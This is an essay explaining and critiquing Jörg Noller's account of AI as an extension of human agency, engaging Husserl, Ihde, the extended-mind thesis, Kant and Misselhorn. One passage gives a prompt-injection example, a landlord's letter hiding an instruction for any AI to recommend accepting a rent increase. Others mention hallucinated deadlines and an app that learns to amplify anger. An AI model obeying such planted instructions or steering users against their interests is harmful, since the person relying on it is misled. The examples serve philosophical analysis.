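# Jörg Noller on AI as an extension of human agency

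## Noller's starting points: everyday life, technology and the extended mind

Extended human agency is the German philosopher Jörg Noller's account of artificial intelligence (AI). Noller describes AI as a process that runs through human activity and extends it, allowing people to pursue their purposes further than they could alone. He calls the account teleological, meaning that it describes AI in terms of purposes, goals and intentions. He rejects the two usual descriptions of AI, as a tool or as an agent, which is something that can act for a purpose. The choice of description matters for ethics because how people understand AI affects whom they hold responsible when it causes harm.

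Noller is a Privatdozent (a lecturer with the German qualification for a professorship) at LMU Munich. His LMU profile, *PD Dr. Jörg Noller*, lists a doctorate in 2015 with a thesis on Kant's concept of autonomy, a habilitation in 2021 on personal forms of life, and interim professorships at Konstanz and Augsburg. He also leads "Philosophy of Digitality", a research network funded by the German Research Foundation. His Kantian training is evident throughout his work, in which being autonomous means setting one's own ends.

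He developed the account between 2022 and 2025, in five texts:

- *Digitalität* (2022), a German essay of 123 pages, which Schwabe published in June 2022.
- *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (2022), an essay on the machine ethics of the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, in the spring 2022 volume of the journal *Existenz*.
- *Extended human agency* (2024), the main statement of the view.
- *Connectionism about human agency* (2024), online since 13 December 2024.
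- *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025), which appeared in November 2025 and applies the view to large language models.

The date of the Misselhorn essay is slightly misleading, because *Existenz* first published it on 22 February 2024, eleven days after Noller submitted *Extended human agency*. The two texts share whole passages.

### Everyday life and digitality

The word "lifeworld" comes from Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people have it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Integration into the Human Lifeworld* (2022), the philosopher Christoph Durt explains it as the world people actually experience and find meaningful in everyday life, rather than a reality they assume lies behind that experience. Someone boiling an egg may know nothing about the physics of water, but she knows how to use the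 pot and the stove and how many minutes are left until breakfast. A physicist measuring the boiling point relies on familiar things too, such as a kettle that stays put and a dial she can read. Every aim, practical or scientific, presupposes a world that is, in Husserl's words, "given prior to all ends".

Noller uses "lifeworld" in a more practical sense, to mean the context of everyday activity, with its patterns (economic, emotional, acoustic, visual, linguistic) and the purposes people want to achieve in it. For example, someone who pastes a foreign landlord's letter into a translation program is dealing with a linguistic pattern, and her purpose is to answer the letter. This practical sense is useful to Noller because he is concerned with artificial neural networks, which find patterns in data. If everyday life consists of patterns, such networks can become part of it.

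Noller's concept of the lifeworld is not quite Husserl's. For Husserl the lifeworld comes before all ends, whereas for Noller ends are part of it. Noller acknowledged in 2024 that he was going beyond Husserl, but in the 2025 paper he attributes the purposive structure to Husserl outright, which hides a step that needs its own defense.

Durt had already reached a similar position. He holds that AI is neither a mere tool nor an artificial subject, and that it enters the lifeworld more intimately than earlier technology because it deals with things that are meaningful to people. A self-driving car must respond to a stop sign in a way that makes sense to humans, even if it "recognizes" the sign by quite different means. Noller cites Durt but objects that his account leaves out AI's role in action.

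Noller uses "digitality" for the everyday side of digital technology, and contrasts it with digitization, the technical process. A shop that scans its paper receipts digitizes them. An example of digitality is a group of friends who arrange every evening out in a shared chat, so that the one friend without a smartphone gradually stops coming. The technology has changed how the friendship works. In the Misselhorn essay, Noller gives three main cases of digitality: the internet, AI, and computer games together with virtual reality.

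Some others in Noller's field define the digital differently. In *Philosophical Digitality Research*, a May 2023 interview published by Geiger, Gramelsberger and colleagues, Gabriele Gramelsberger counts only computer-controlled things as digital. Sybille Krämer finds digitality already in the alphabet, which breaks the continuous flow of speech into pieces that writers can recombine. Noller places himself between them and starts from how things are used. Krämer also worries that talk of "virtual" reality makes people forget the electricity it runs on. Noller answers with the example of a banknote, whose value is virtual but still real, although it has a material basis.

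The banknote example helps distinguish a simulation from a virtual version. A simulation copies the structure of its original, whereas a virtual version, in Noller's sense, need only serve the same purpose and may do so through a different causal process. An email, for example, delivers a message without paper, a stamp or an envelope. If AI is virtual in this sense, it can realize intelligence without working like a brain.

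In *Rezension*, his review of *Digitalität*, Christian Zolles (2022) welcomed Noller's clear distinction between digitality and digitization. He was less sure about so readily accepting Noller's mixture of Kantian philosophy, phenomenology, media theory and the study of games. The same doubt applies to Noller's later papers, which borrow concepts freely without always adopting what came with them.

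### People and their devices

Noller draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde, who distinguished four kinds of relation between people and technology. In an embodiment relation, a person perceives the world through a device, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, she has to read the device, as when she must understand the number on a thermometer to know that it is cold outside. The course provider FutureLearn writes the first relation as (human – technology) → world, grouping the technology with the human, and the second as human → (technology – world), grouping it with the world.

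In an alterity relation, a person deals with the technology itself, as something other than herself. Bakker (2019), in *Don Ihde and generational responses to digital technology*, gives the personal computer as an example, and Ihde also thought computers were typical of this relation. People hardly notice background relations, such as their relation to a refrigerator humming in the next room.

Noller finds that none of Ihde's four technological relationships fits AI, and adds an "extension relation", in which AI is part of human action. Others had enlarged Ihde's list before him. Marco Nørskov's *Revisiting Ihde's fourfold "technological relationships"* instead reduces alterity and background relations to proportions between the relations in which a device mediates the world. If that reduction works, Noller would have to show that his extension relation is not just another mixture of looking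 through a device and reading it.

Noller also borrows the concept of a level of abstraction from Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information. A level of abstraction is the set of features used to describe a thing. A tenant describes a flat by its rent and noise, while a heating engineer describes it by its walls and windows, and neither is mistaken. Floridi describes AI at the level of information. At this level, some programs count as artificial agents, because people and programs both process information. Noller keeps the method but describes AI at the level of purposes, because he wants a single level that covers both persons and AI as they occur in everyday life.

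For Floridi, the right level of abstraction depends on what one wants to explain. Describing AI by its purposes is sensible for someone asking how it affects human action, but less obviously so for a security engineer who wants to predict what a system will do next. This approach also risks circularity, which Noller does not discuss. If one describes AI only by its purposes, and holds that those purposes come from people, AI will look like an extension of people whatever else is true of it.

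### Otto's notebook and the four Es

The word "extended" refers to a thesis that Andy Clark and David Chalmers defend in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that thinking can happen partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players therefore often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Everyone would call this process thinking if it took place in the head, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to withhold the word because part of it happens on a screen.

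Clark and Chalmers then turn from thinking to belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, and that the notebook held his belief.

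Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

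They leave open whether belief strictly requires the last of these. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about processing from the claim about belief, which she calls the more contentious.

Noller uses language to connect the case of Otto to AI. Clark and Chalmers treat language as one of the main ways thinking extends into the world, as when a philosopher works out her ideas by writing them down. Neural networks operate on huge bodies of human language, so Noller concludes that they extend human thinking. He adds that language carries purposes, and that the networks therefore extend human action.

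This addition is Noller's own. Clark and Chalmers say that a Scrabble player's shuffling of the tiles on her rack is "not part of action; it is part of thought". Noller also doesn't check whether AI has the features of Otto's notebook, and it would meet only some of them. A chatbot on a phone is always at hand and easy to consult, and some users believe whatever it produces. But they did not write its contents and have not endorsed them beforehand. Noller could reply that he is writing about the action of whole communities, not one man's beliefs. That seems right, but then the Otto example is only an analogy and offers little support for his view.

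By 2025 Noller had placed the view within 4E cognition, a family of theories that treat thinking as embodied, embedded, enactive and extended. A baker's work illustrates all four. She judges the dough with her hands (embodied), in a kitchen whose layout guides her next move (embedded), learns what the dough needs by working it (enactive), and uses a timer instead of her own memory to keep track of the oven (extended).

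The example of the baker sounds rather cozy, and Noller reports three critics who make this complaint about the 4E literature. Aagaard speaks of a "dogma of harmony" and points to people who pick up their phones against their better judgment. Slaby describes how institutions and technologies can shape people's feelings and habits from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen adds that writing and the old arts of memory generally served the person who used them, while many digital systems serve a company whose interests differ from the user's. This last criticism matters most for Noller's view, since an extension of my agency that serves someone else's profit is at best partly mine. He accepts it as a limit on the optimism of 4E theories. He also concedes that language models lack the bodily grounding central to these theories, and says that they take part in human sense-making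 through language alone.

### Neither subject nor object: the exchange with Misselhorn

Noller developed the earliest version of his thesis about AI in a disagreement with Misselhorn. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), she places AI systems on a spectrum between human beings and mere artifacts. She holds that agency comes in degrees, depending on how intelligent a thing is and how far it operates without outside intervention. On her view, a robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy in this technical sense. A chess program is an agent because it pursues the goal of winning and its programmers, who play far worse than it does, cannot determine its moves. Some systems may even be moral agents in a functional sense, because they process morally relevant information, but Misselhorn denies that they are responsible for what they do.

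Noller shares her wish for a middle way between treating AI as a mere device and expecting it to duplicate the human mind, but he objects to looking for it in individual machines. When people focus on robots, they ask whether a robot is somebody or something. Noller would rather ask about the processes that guide robots. He describes these processes as modular functions that do not exist independently of the people who conceive them and set their goals, so on his view AI is neither a subject nor an object.

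Noller calls this "interobjective". He takes the term from the philosopher Yuk Hui, who uses it in a technical sense for relations between digital objects (for example, a photograph and its tags). Noller applies it to the world that people share. He contrasts AI with a hammer, which does not change with the carpenter's tastes. AI takes in its users' preferences and feeds them back, so people who use it are indirectly dealing with themselves. This also means that if someone manipulates the data, people get bad guidance from AI.

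In *Extended human agency*, Noller reuses a passage from the essay but replaces "interobjectivity" with "AI-extended human agency". The older term returns in the 2025 paper, where Noller credits it to the French sociologist Bruno Latour and then mentions Hui.

Misselhorn replied to Noller in the same volume of *Existenz* with *Artificial Systems—Agents or Processes?* (2022). She deliberately puts his view in a stronger form, in which everything reduces to impersonal processes, and objects to its consequences. She argues that only agents can be responsible, so in a world of processes nobody could be held responsible. She also argues that Noller's appeal to the lifeworld counts against him, because in everyday life people distinguish agents from artifacts. They interact with AI systems easily enough, but as separate parties. Because physical things have boundaries, removing the one between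 human and machine would require moving into virtual reality, and in the end perhaps connecting brains to computers or uploading them. Misselhorn suspects that Noller's humanism would then turn into its opposite.

The charge about processes goes too far. Noller reduces the machine to a process, but not the human being who sets its goals, so there is still someone to hold responsible. Her point about everyday life is harder to answer. People who argue with a chatbot do seem to be facing something other than themselves, and a philosopher who starts from lived experience cannot simply dismiss that. Noller partly admits this when he warns of AI that confronts people as an alien technological object. In the essay he wrote that once AI is part of the lifeworld, the question of whether it is a subject or an agent "no longer arises". In *Extended human agency* he changed this to "no longer primarily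 arises".

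## The argument that AI extends human purposes

Noller's argument in *Extended human agency* has six steps, though he doesn't number his premises and spreads them over several parts of the paper. Machine translation is one of his own examples (he mentions DeepL), so the example of the foreign landlord's letter can be used again, this time with a tenant in Lisbon who cannot read Portuguese.

1. Intelligence is the capacity to realize purposes. People and machines can both do this by recognizing patterns and following rules. Translating the letter counts as intelligent because it achieves something: the tenant can now read it.
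2. Everyday life consists of patterns and purposes, in this case the Portuguese text and the tenant's wish to answer it.
3. A neural network works on a database, the body of human-made data on which developers train it, and this data carries human meanings and aims. A translation network learns from texts that people wrote because they wanted to sell something, settle a dispute or tell a story.
4. The network also works by means of algorithms, and an algorithm serves a purpose that someone has given it. In this case the purpose is to produce an English text that means the same as the Portuguese one.
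5. When people use the network in daily life, it therefore realizes human purposes. It needs someone to start it, and the program translates the letter because the tenant wants to answer it.
6. Whatever realizes human purposes in this way is part of human action. None of Ihde's four relations fits this, which is why Noller adds the extension relation. The tenant answers the letter, and the program's work is part of her answering it.

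### Purposes in data and code

Noller's definition of intelligence is broad enough to cover even an organism's biological purposes, and the purposes need not belong to the thing that serves them. A thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees by following a rule, would therefore have a little intelligence too. Noller can accept this, but then intelligence in his sense cannot distinguish AI from ordinary devices, and the difference has to come from the data and the algorithms.

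Noller describes training data as social, since texts he publishes on the internet, for example, may become part of it. Following the philosopher Cameron Buckner, he holds that a network moves from many individual examples to a general pattern, such as whatever thousands of scans of diseased lungs have in common. He adds that such a pattern can serve as a concept, and therefore as a reason for action. That last step needs more argument. A doctor may order a biopsy because a program has marked a shadow on a scan, but the shadow is a reason only for someone who cares whether the patient is ill.

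Noller uses R. K. Hill's 2016 definition of an algorithm as a finite set of abstract instructions, given as commands, "accomplishing a given purpose, under given provisions". This definition suits a neural network less well than a program that someone writes line by line, because the network's developers write only the procedure by which it learns. The purpose of that procedure is to bring the network's output closer to the examples, and nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows.

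Noller offers a partial answer when he cites a description of training as "a fine art", in which developers make subtle adjustments to the algorithm and the training set. Human purposes enter through the developers' judgment of what counts as a good result. But a network can give good results in training and still have learned a rule that nobody intended.

In the essay on Misselhorn, Noller compares data and algorithms to Kant's intuitions (what the senses deliver) and concepts. Kant held that thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind, and Noller writes that algorithms without data are likewise empty and data without algorithms is blind. The comparison explains why he refuses to describe AI as mere calculation. However, Kant's basic concepts do not come from experience, whereas a network gets its patterns from the data. In 2025 Noller followed Buckner in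 describing machine learning as a form of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. That description fits the technology better than the comparison with Kant.

Noller calls his approach "connectionism", a term that in cognitive science means explaining thought by networks of simple units whose connections change as they learn. He uses the term in the title of *Connectionism about human agency*, in the 2025 volume of *AI & Society*. Later that year he cited that paper, together with *Extended human agency*, for the idea that human practices, patterns in language and algorithms shape one another. This idea emphasizes the interactions between data, code and users more than what the data and code each contain.

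### The extension relation

Noller arrives at the extension relation by elimination. He rules out an alterity relation, in which people face a technology as something other than themselves, because AI is part of everyday life, and a background relation because it would understate AI's importance. A hermeneutic relation, in which people read a device, leaves out their contributions to AI's database. An embodiment relation, as with glasses, comes closest, but glasses are an artifact, and Noller regards AI as a process in which people are involved.

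The reason for excluding alterity is weak, because personal computers and refrigerators are also part of everyday life, and Ihde still placed them in the alterity and background relations. Embodiment is also a problem, because Noller quotes Ihde's description of it as "the symbiosis of artifact and user within a human action", which is very close to what Noller means by extension.

The remaining difference is that people who use AI also supply the database it learns from, which nobody does for a pair of glasses. Noller calls them "prosumers", Alvin Toffler's word for people who both produce and consume. But users play this role as a group. The tenant in Lisbon may never contribute a sentence to the translation program, and if the program doesn't store her letter, she uses it much as she would use a dictionary. Noller could reply that she belongs to a community whose writing made the program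 possible, and he does say that extended agency can be collective. In that case, AI extends the community's agency first and hers only indirectly.

### Four accounts that Noller rejects

According to the simulation account, AI imitates human intelligence. Noller finds this account in Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator questions a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which. A computer then takes the place of one of them, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The philosopher John Searle later objected that computers can simulate thinking but not duplicate it, because they process symbols according to their form (syntax) and have no access to their meaning (semantics).

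Noller replies that the difference between simulation and duplication matters only to someone who treats the machine as a subject. The tenant wants to know what her landlord wrote, and she finds out whether or not the program understands Portuguese. Noller thus sets Searle's question aside without answering it. He might have done better to agree with Searle. Noller wants to show that the purposes AI serves come from people, and this must be so if only people can supply meaning.

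In 2025 Noller views Turing more favorably, now reading his game as a test of how well a machine takes part in conversation. He also directly challenges Searle's premise, arguing that meaning also arises in people's dealings with one another and with their surroundings, not from inner representations alone.

The instrumentalist account treats AI as just a tool. Noller thinks this trivializes AI by separating it from the purposes it serves. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed to improve people's intellectual effectiveness by treating them and their equipment as a single system. Noller welcomes the idea of a single system but objects to the standard of effectiveness, which he considers merely quantitative. He believes that AI can also extend people's will, emotions and power of judgment.

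That is a little unfair to Engelbart. In a passage that Noller quotes in the essay on Misselhorn, Engelbart hoped for solutions to problems that "before seemed insoluble", which is more than doing the same work faster. Noller also leaves open how AI would extend someone's will. One possibility is an assistant that helps a smoker keep her resolution to quit by sending a message at the hour when she usually gives in, but an instrumentalist would call that assistant a tool.

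The anthropomorphic account describes AI as human-like. Noller objects that this account makes intelligence the property of a subject and tempts people to attribute moral qualities to the system itself. In his view, AI always needs a purpose from outside for what it does, so it is not a second subject to which such qualities could be attributed.

The indifference account predicts that human and artificial intelligence will merge, as in Ray Kurzweil's idea of a technological singularity. Noller mostly leaves the criticism to Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, who call such ideas "Silicon Valley ideology". An argument of his own would help, because he too writes that the distinction between human and machine is becoming "increasingly less important". His main difference from Kurzweil is that he thinks the purposes still come from people, however closely human and machine processes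 interlock. His arguments against the anthropomorphic and indifference accounts therefore both depend on the claim that AI's purposes are human.

This list differs from the one in Noller's earlier essay on Misselhorn, where he also rejected the "dramatization" of AI as a danger and did not list simulation separately. The objection to dramatization remains in the conclusion of the 2024 paper, where he recommends seeing AI as part of a system of people, laws and norms instead of as a potential threat. But such a system can also be dangerous, so accepting his description is no reason to worry less.

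### Language models and feedback

In his 2025 paper, Noller applies the account to large language models, which he calls "linguistic enactors" because they take part in conversation without a living body. Otto's notebook contains whatever he last wrote in it, and a recommendation system matches people's past behavior with similar items. A language model, by contrast, composes new text in response to what the user has just written. The tenant can ask it whether her landlord is being rude, reject its draft reply as too meek, and get a firmer one.

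This responsiveness has a drawback that Noller mentions, prompt injection, in which people steer a model's output by putting carefully written instructions into the text it processes. Suppose the landlord's letter contains an instruction in tiny print for any AI system to recommend accepting the rent increase. If the trick works, the model serves the landlord's purpose while the tenant believes it is serving hers.

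Noller also adopts the idea of "human–AI coevolution" from Pedreschi and colleagues, who describe a loop in which people and algorithms keep influencing each other. For example, a music service recommends songs based on what its listeners have played. They play some of those songs, and the next version of the service learns from that. After enough rounds, it becomes hard to tell how much the service has followed its listeners' taste and how much it has shaped that taste. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that such loops can polarize opinion or make people behave more alike.

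Noller concludes that AI shapes the "field of possible intentions" open to people, but adds that language models have no ends of their own. He describes them as next-word predictors that recombine statistical regularities, and compares their influence to that of architecture or public institutions. This description is too narrow even by his own account, since he mentions elsewhere that developers also train models on human feedback. The comparison with architecture is also awkward for his argument, because a hospital's corridors influence where visitors go, but few people would say they extend the visitors' agency.

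The feedback loops raise a problem for Noller's 2024 argument, in which purposes start with people and AI extends them. If AI also helps to form those purposes, it may be extending aims that its users would not otherwise have had. Friends and books influence people's aims too, so influence alone doesn't make an aim someone else's. But Noller now needs a way to distinguish an AI system that develops a person's purposes from one that replaces them, and the idea of coevolution doesn't provide one.

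Noller calls hallucination, in which a model produces fluent but false statements, a "decisive test case" for his account. He draws on Kalai and colleagues, who found that models learn to guess because training rewards a confident answer over an admission of ignorance, much as students guess in an exam where a blank earns nothing. For Noller, a hallucination is a failure within a shared process of making sense of things. If the model invents a landlord's deadline and the tenant rushes to meet it, the error has become part of what she does.

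This describes well how such errors do harm, but it gives little reason to favor either Noller's view or the view that AI is a tool. A thermometer is a tool, and people who rely on one that reads ten degrees too high will also choose the wrong coat. Noller's proposed remedy, "human–machine co-regulation", presumably includes checking what the model produces, but people should check an unreliable thermometer too.

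Model collapse is better evidence for his argument. Shumailov and colleagues found that when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the new models lose rare patterns and their output becomes poorer and more uniform. Noller takes this to show what happens when AI loses its connection to everyday life. The finding does suggest that language models continue to depend on human writing, but a loss of variety doesn't show that they depend on human purposes.

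### Whose purposes?

Human data does not determine whose purposes a system serves. A language model learns from letters by both landlords and tenants, so it can draft a rent increase or a complaint about one. Learning from people also does not guarantee that a system will serve human purposes. A child learns all her words from other people, but what she goes on to want is her own. Some programs learn chess by playing against themselves, without any human games, yet they play to win because their developers chose that goal. Noller's argument is therefore stronger when he appeals to the goals people set in training and use than when he appeals to the data.

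In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa also argues that a theory of artificial agency must be teleological, and she locates the human goals in the design of AI systems. But she allows that a system may identify and pursue goals by itself while depending on the goals that people built into it. If she is right, a system whose goals originate with humans may still be an agent, contrary to what Noller supposes.

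It is also unclear how an extension differs from a very good tool. *AI4People*, an ethical framework from 2018, compares AI to engines and predicts that it will "hugely enhance human agency" without a new kind of relation. One might answer that an extension changes what people want, whereas a tool only helps them get it. With a translation program, the tenant may decide to dispute a rent increase that she would otherwise have paid. But a car can have the same effect if someone buys one and then decides to look for a job in the next town. AI probably does this more often and in more areas of life, because so much of what people do involves language, but that is a difference of degree, and Noller wants a difference in kind.

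Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he trusted it automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not trust a language model's output this way, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". This is awkward for Noller because the tenant who believes every translation is closer to Otto's case, while the one who checks important sentences with a neighbor is using the program properly, as co-regulation would require.

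Clark himself has been more welcoming, according to *Doom Researching* (2026). He thinks generative AI can in principle be part of extended thinking if users practice "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning that they remain critical about what they hand over. This view would suit Noller, though it relaxes the condition that Otto's case illustrates. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders", for systems that users need not trust automatically. Such systems carry risks that notebooks do not, including manipulation, dependency and the loss of the ability they extend.

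Even if AI extends the mind, it may not extend the agent. Suppose that Otto plans a theft in his notebook, commits it, and later knows of it only from reading his entry. The notebook may hold his memory of the theft, but a court would punish only Otto. He made the decision and experienced the act as his own. Chalmers has argued that consciousness does not extend into notebooks, because their contents must pass through the senses before guiding behavior. If being an agent requires conscious awareness of acting, one can accept that Otto's memory extends into his notebook but deny that his agency does.

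Whether this objection succeeds depends on what agency is. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares a concept of agency based on intentions with the enactivist one, which starts from the way living things produce and maintain themselves. She argues that only the enactivist concept could make a system of people and machines an autonomous agent. Noller calls his account enactivist, but this concept does not help him here, because the tenant and her translation program do not maintain themselves as a unit. She goes on living after she closes the program, which other people can still use.

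Noller doesn't need such a combined agent if he means only that the tenant acts and that AI extends the reach of her action. The 2024 paper mostly supports this modest reading, since it says the purposes come from human beings. In 2025, however, he writes that agency "emerges relationally" and is not located solely in the human or the machine. This is close to Kropp and Renner's argument, in a 2026 article on healthcare, that people and automated systems act through a shared "co-agency". The modest reading avoids the objection about Otto, but it makes Noller's view harder to distinguish from the view that AI is a very good tool.

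## Whether an AI system can be autonomous

Noller's view depends on the claim that AI's purposes come from people. In Kant's terms, he argues that people can be autonomous, whereas AI is always heteronomous, meaning it pursues ends that someone or something else has set.

### Kant's distinction and Noller's

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes an autonomous will as one that is a law to itself. It acts on principles that it could accept as laws for everyone. A heteronomous will takes its principle from something it happens to want. Kant's example is a person who tells the truth to keep a good reputation. If lying stopped hurting that reputation, the person would have no reason left to be honest.

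In *Extended human agency*, Noller defines autonomy more simply, calling intelligence autonomous if it realizes a purpose it has given itself and heteronomous if the purpose comes from elsewhere. By this definition, a woman who decides to get rich and works out how to do it is using autonomous intelligence, but Kant would call her will heteronomous if her desire for money determines how she acts. Noller thus keeps the idea of setting one's own ends but leaves out the moral law. He applies the definition to AI, writing that what AI does is "always heteronomously interested and motivated" and has to be started by autonomous human beings.

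For Kant, heteronomy is also a condition of beings who have a will and could be autonomous. A translation program, like a dictionary, has no will, so it cannot fall short of autonomy in this way. Noller therefore cannot mean "heteronomy" in Kant's full sense, because that would imply that AI has a will.

He comes closer to Kant in the essay on Misselhorn, where he quotes Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment. Kant criticizes people who follow "statutes and formulas" instead of using their own understanding, and calls such formulas "the leg cuffs of a perpetual immaturity". Noller warns that algorithms could become formulas of this kind, for example when they serve economic ends. The tenant in Lisbon would be heteronomous in this sense if she paid the rent increase simply because a program recommended it, since she could have judged for herself.

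The same essay discusses war robots and self-driving vehicles. Noller denies that they are autonomous in the ordinary sense, since programmers or users give them their purposes, but he is willing to call them "hypothetically autonomous". He doesn't explain the phrase, but it probably alludes to Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want a certain end. Once a passenger has chosen a destination, a self-driving car can choose its route, lane and speed, but it has no destination of its own. If this reading is right, Noller is crediting the car with skill in finding means, which Kant would not have called autonomy.

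### Two kinds of judgment

Noller also grants AI a kind of "determining" judgment but denies it "reflective" judgment. The terms come from Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Determining judgment applies an existing general concept to a particular case, as when a customs officer classes a parcel as footwear. Reflective judgment starts from the case and looks for a concept that fits it, as when a botanist finds a plant that fits no known genus and has to work out where it belongs.

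This is hard to reconcile with Noller's description of neural networks, which he says move from many individual examples to a general pattern. That looks more like the botanist's work than the customs officer's. He could reply that reflective judgment, according to Kant, has no given rule and must supply its own principle, whereas a network's developers supply its principle when they decide which results the training will reward. This reply preserves the distinction, but it makes the point about judgment depend on the claim that people set AI's standards, so the point is no longer separate evidence for that claim.

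### The 2025 qualification

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller is more cautious, warning that it may be misleading to call AI itself teleological. He argues that language models have no ends of their own, so their apparent purposiveness reflects their place in human practices. For example, a model's draft of a letter disputing a rent increase seems purposeful because people use such letters to dispute rent increases.

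Noller supports this with the work of Segundo-Ortin, who treats agency as a relation between an organism and its surroundings rather than a series of mental states inside it. But if an organism's purposes also arise from a relation, that origin cannot be what makes AI's purposes merely apparent. The difference would have to lie in the organism's living body. Noller mentions the body but does not include it in his 2024 definition of autonomous intelligence.

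Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, he calls AI "semi-agentive" and writes that language models introduce "new teleological orientations", such as filtering, ranking and generating content. Both phrases seem to contradict the qualification, but much less so in context. "Semi-agentive" follows Haraldsen's criticism that digital systems often serve companies rather than users, so the purposes an AI system serves may be the company's. For example, a video app that keeps a user watching longer than she intended works against her purpose because doing so serves its owner's. An orientation can also be new to the people who use AI without having originated in the machine.

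This explanation doesn't cover orientations that nobody chose. Suppose the company asks only for longer viewing times, and the app learns that angry videos hold people's attention longest. Neither the company nor the viewers wanted more anger, and the app did not freely choose it as an end. Noller could call it a side effect of the end the company set. But the app now steers people in a direction nobody intended, and the contrast between ends set by oneself and ends set by others doesn't describe this well.

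### Four meanings of "autonomous"

People who disagree about whether AI is autonomous often mean different things by the word. It has at least four meanings here:

- Working unsupervised, which is what engineers often mean. A dishwasher does this once someone has pressed the button.
- Choosing subgoals, or intermediate steps toward a given end. If the tenant asks a program to get her deposit back, it might decide to look up the legal deadline first.
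- Setting final ends, or deciding what to pursue for its own sake, as when a lawyer gives up her practice to paint.
- Moral self-legislation, which is Kant's autonomy. A person binds herself to principles that she could accept as laws for everyone.

Noller denies that AI can set final ends or legislate morally for itself. His phrase "hypothetically autonomous" allows for unsupervised work and subgoals. He does not separate setting final ends from moral self-legislation, although a system could do one without the other. A machine that decided for itself to make collecting stamps its only final end would be a counterexample to the claim that AI is always heteronomous, but it would be no closer to moral autonomy in Kant's sense.

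Noller also leaves it unclear whether "always" refers to existing AI systems or to any possible AI. If he means existing systems, new ones could prove him wrong. If he means any possible AI, he needs an argument that no machine could ever set a final end, and he doesn't give one.

### Agents with borrowed goals

Popa's main example of an agent whose goals come from people is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognize warning signs that nobody listed and decide to suggest a helpline. The program has chosen a subgoal, but the goal of improving the user's health comes from its designers. Popa contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction are part of their biology. Even if scientists built artificial organisms that could reproduce, she argues, the aims of the research project would explain why the organisms reproduced.

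Popa concludes that such a program can have "minimal agency" but not moral agency. She takes the concept of minimal agency from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which defines an agent as something distinct from its surroundings that acts in them by itself, according to a goal or norm. Because Popa allows the norm to come from outside, a heteronomous system can be an agent on her account. Noller's criterion gives him no obvious reason to disagree, since a system whose goals come from outside may still act on them.

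Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, start from the same definition but reach the opposite conclusion about language models. They require the norm to come from the system's own effort to stay in existence. Their main example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Because the bacterium continually produces its own parts and the membrane around them, some substances are good for it and others are bad, and it adjusts its movements accordingly.

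ChatGPT does not meet these conditions. People built it and keep it running, its standard of success comes from its training, and it mostly reacts to prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a model becomes less reactive when additional software lets it plan and give itself instructions. They still call language models automatic rather than autonomous, because the models can carry out long series of operations without help but cannot define their own norms.

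This supports Noller's conclusion for a different reason. A bacterium is autonomous in this biological sense, though it hardly chooses its ends. A program that had to earn money to rent its servers, and stopped running when the money ran out, would be closer to the bacterium because its existence would depend on what it did, even if a person had given it every goal it had. Noller would still call it heteronomous. Barandiaran and Almendros would have to consider whether it also produced itself in the right way, and they leave open that genuine digital agency may be possible in the future.

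Barandiaran and Almendros also describe a kind of influence that is hard to fit into Noller's account. When a language model completes sentences as someone types, it offers words that she may accept as her own before she has decided what to write. They call this "midtended" agency, because the machine helps form the intention as well as carry it out. Suppose the tenant types "I would like to" and the program suggests "end my lease". She had only meant to complain about the rent, but the suggestion makes her realize that she does want to leave, and she accepts it.

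Ending the lease seems to have been her purpose, since she could have deleted the words. If so, a person makes an end their own by accepting it after consideration, even if they did not think of it first. If this is enough for people, Noller cannot show that AI is heteronomous just by pointing out that its goals came from someone else. He must also show that AI cannot consider those goals and accept or reject them.

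### Free choice without original ends

The philosopher Christian List leaves the origin of goals aside altogether. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will:

- The system is an intentional agent, which acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It has causal control, so that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

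For example, someone who raises her hand to vote has causal control if she would not have raised it without intending to vote, and would have raised it in similar circumstances when she did intend to. A reflex does not depend on her intentions in this way.

For List, a system meets the conditions if people can explain its behavior better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. He says a thermostat and a chess computer both fail this test, because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well. A more complex AI system might pass if no other explanation were feasible. Running on deterministic code, in which each state fixes the next, wouldn't disqualify it. List holds that a system can have real alternatives when described as an agent, even if a description of its circuits allows only one outcome.

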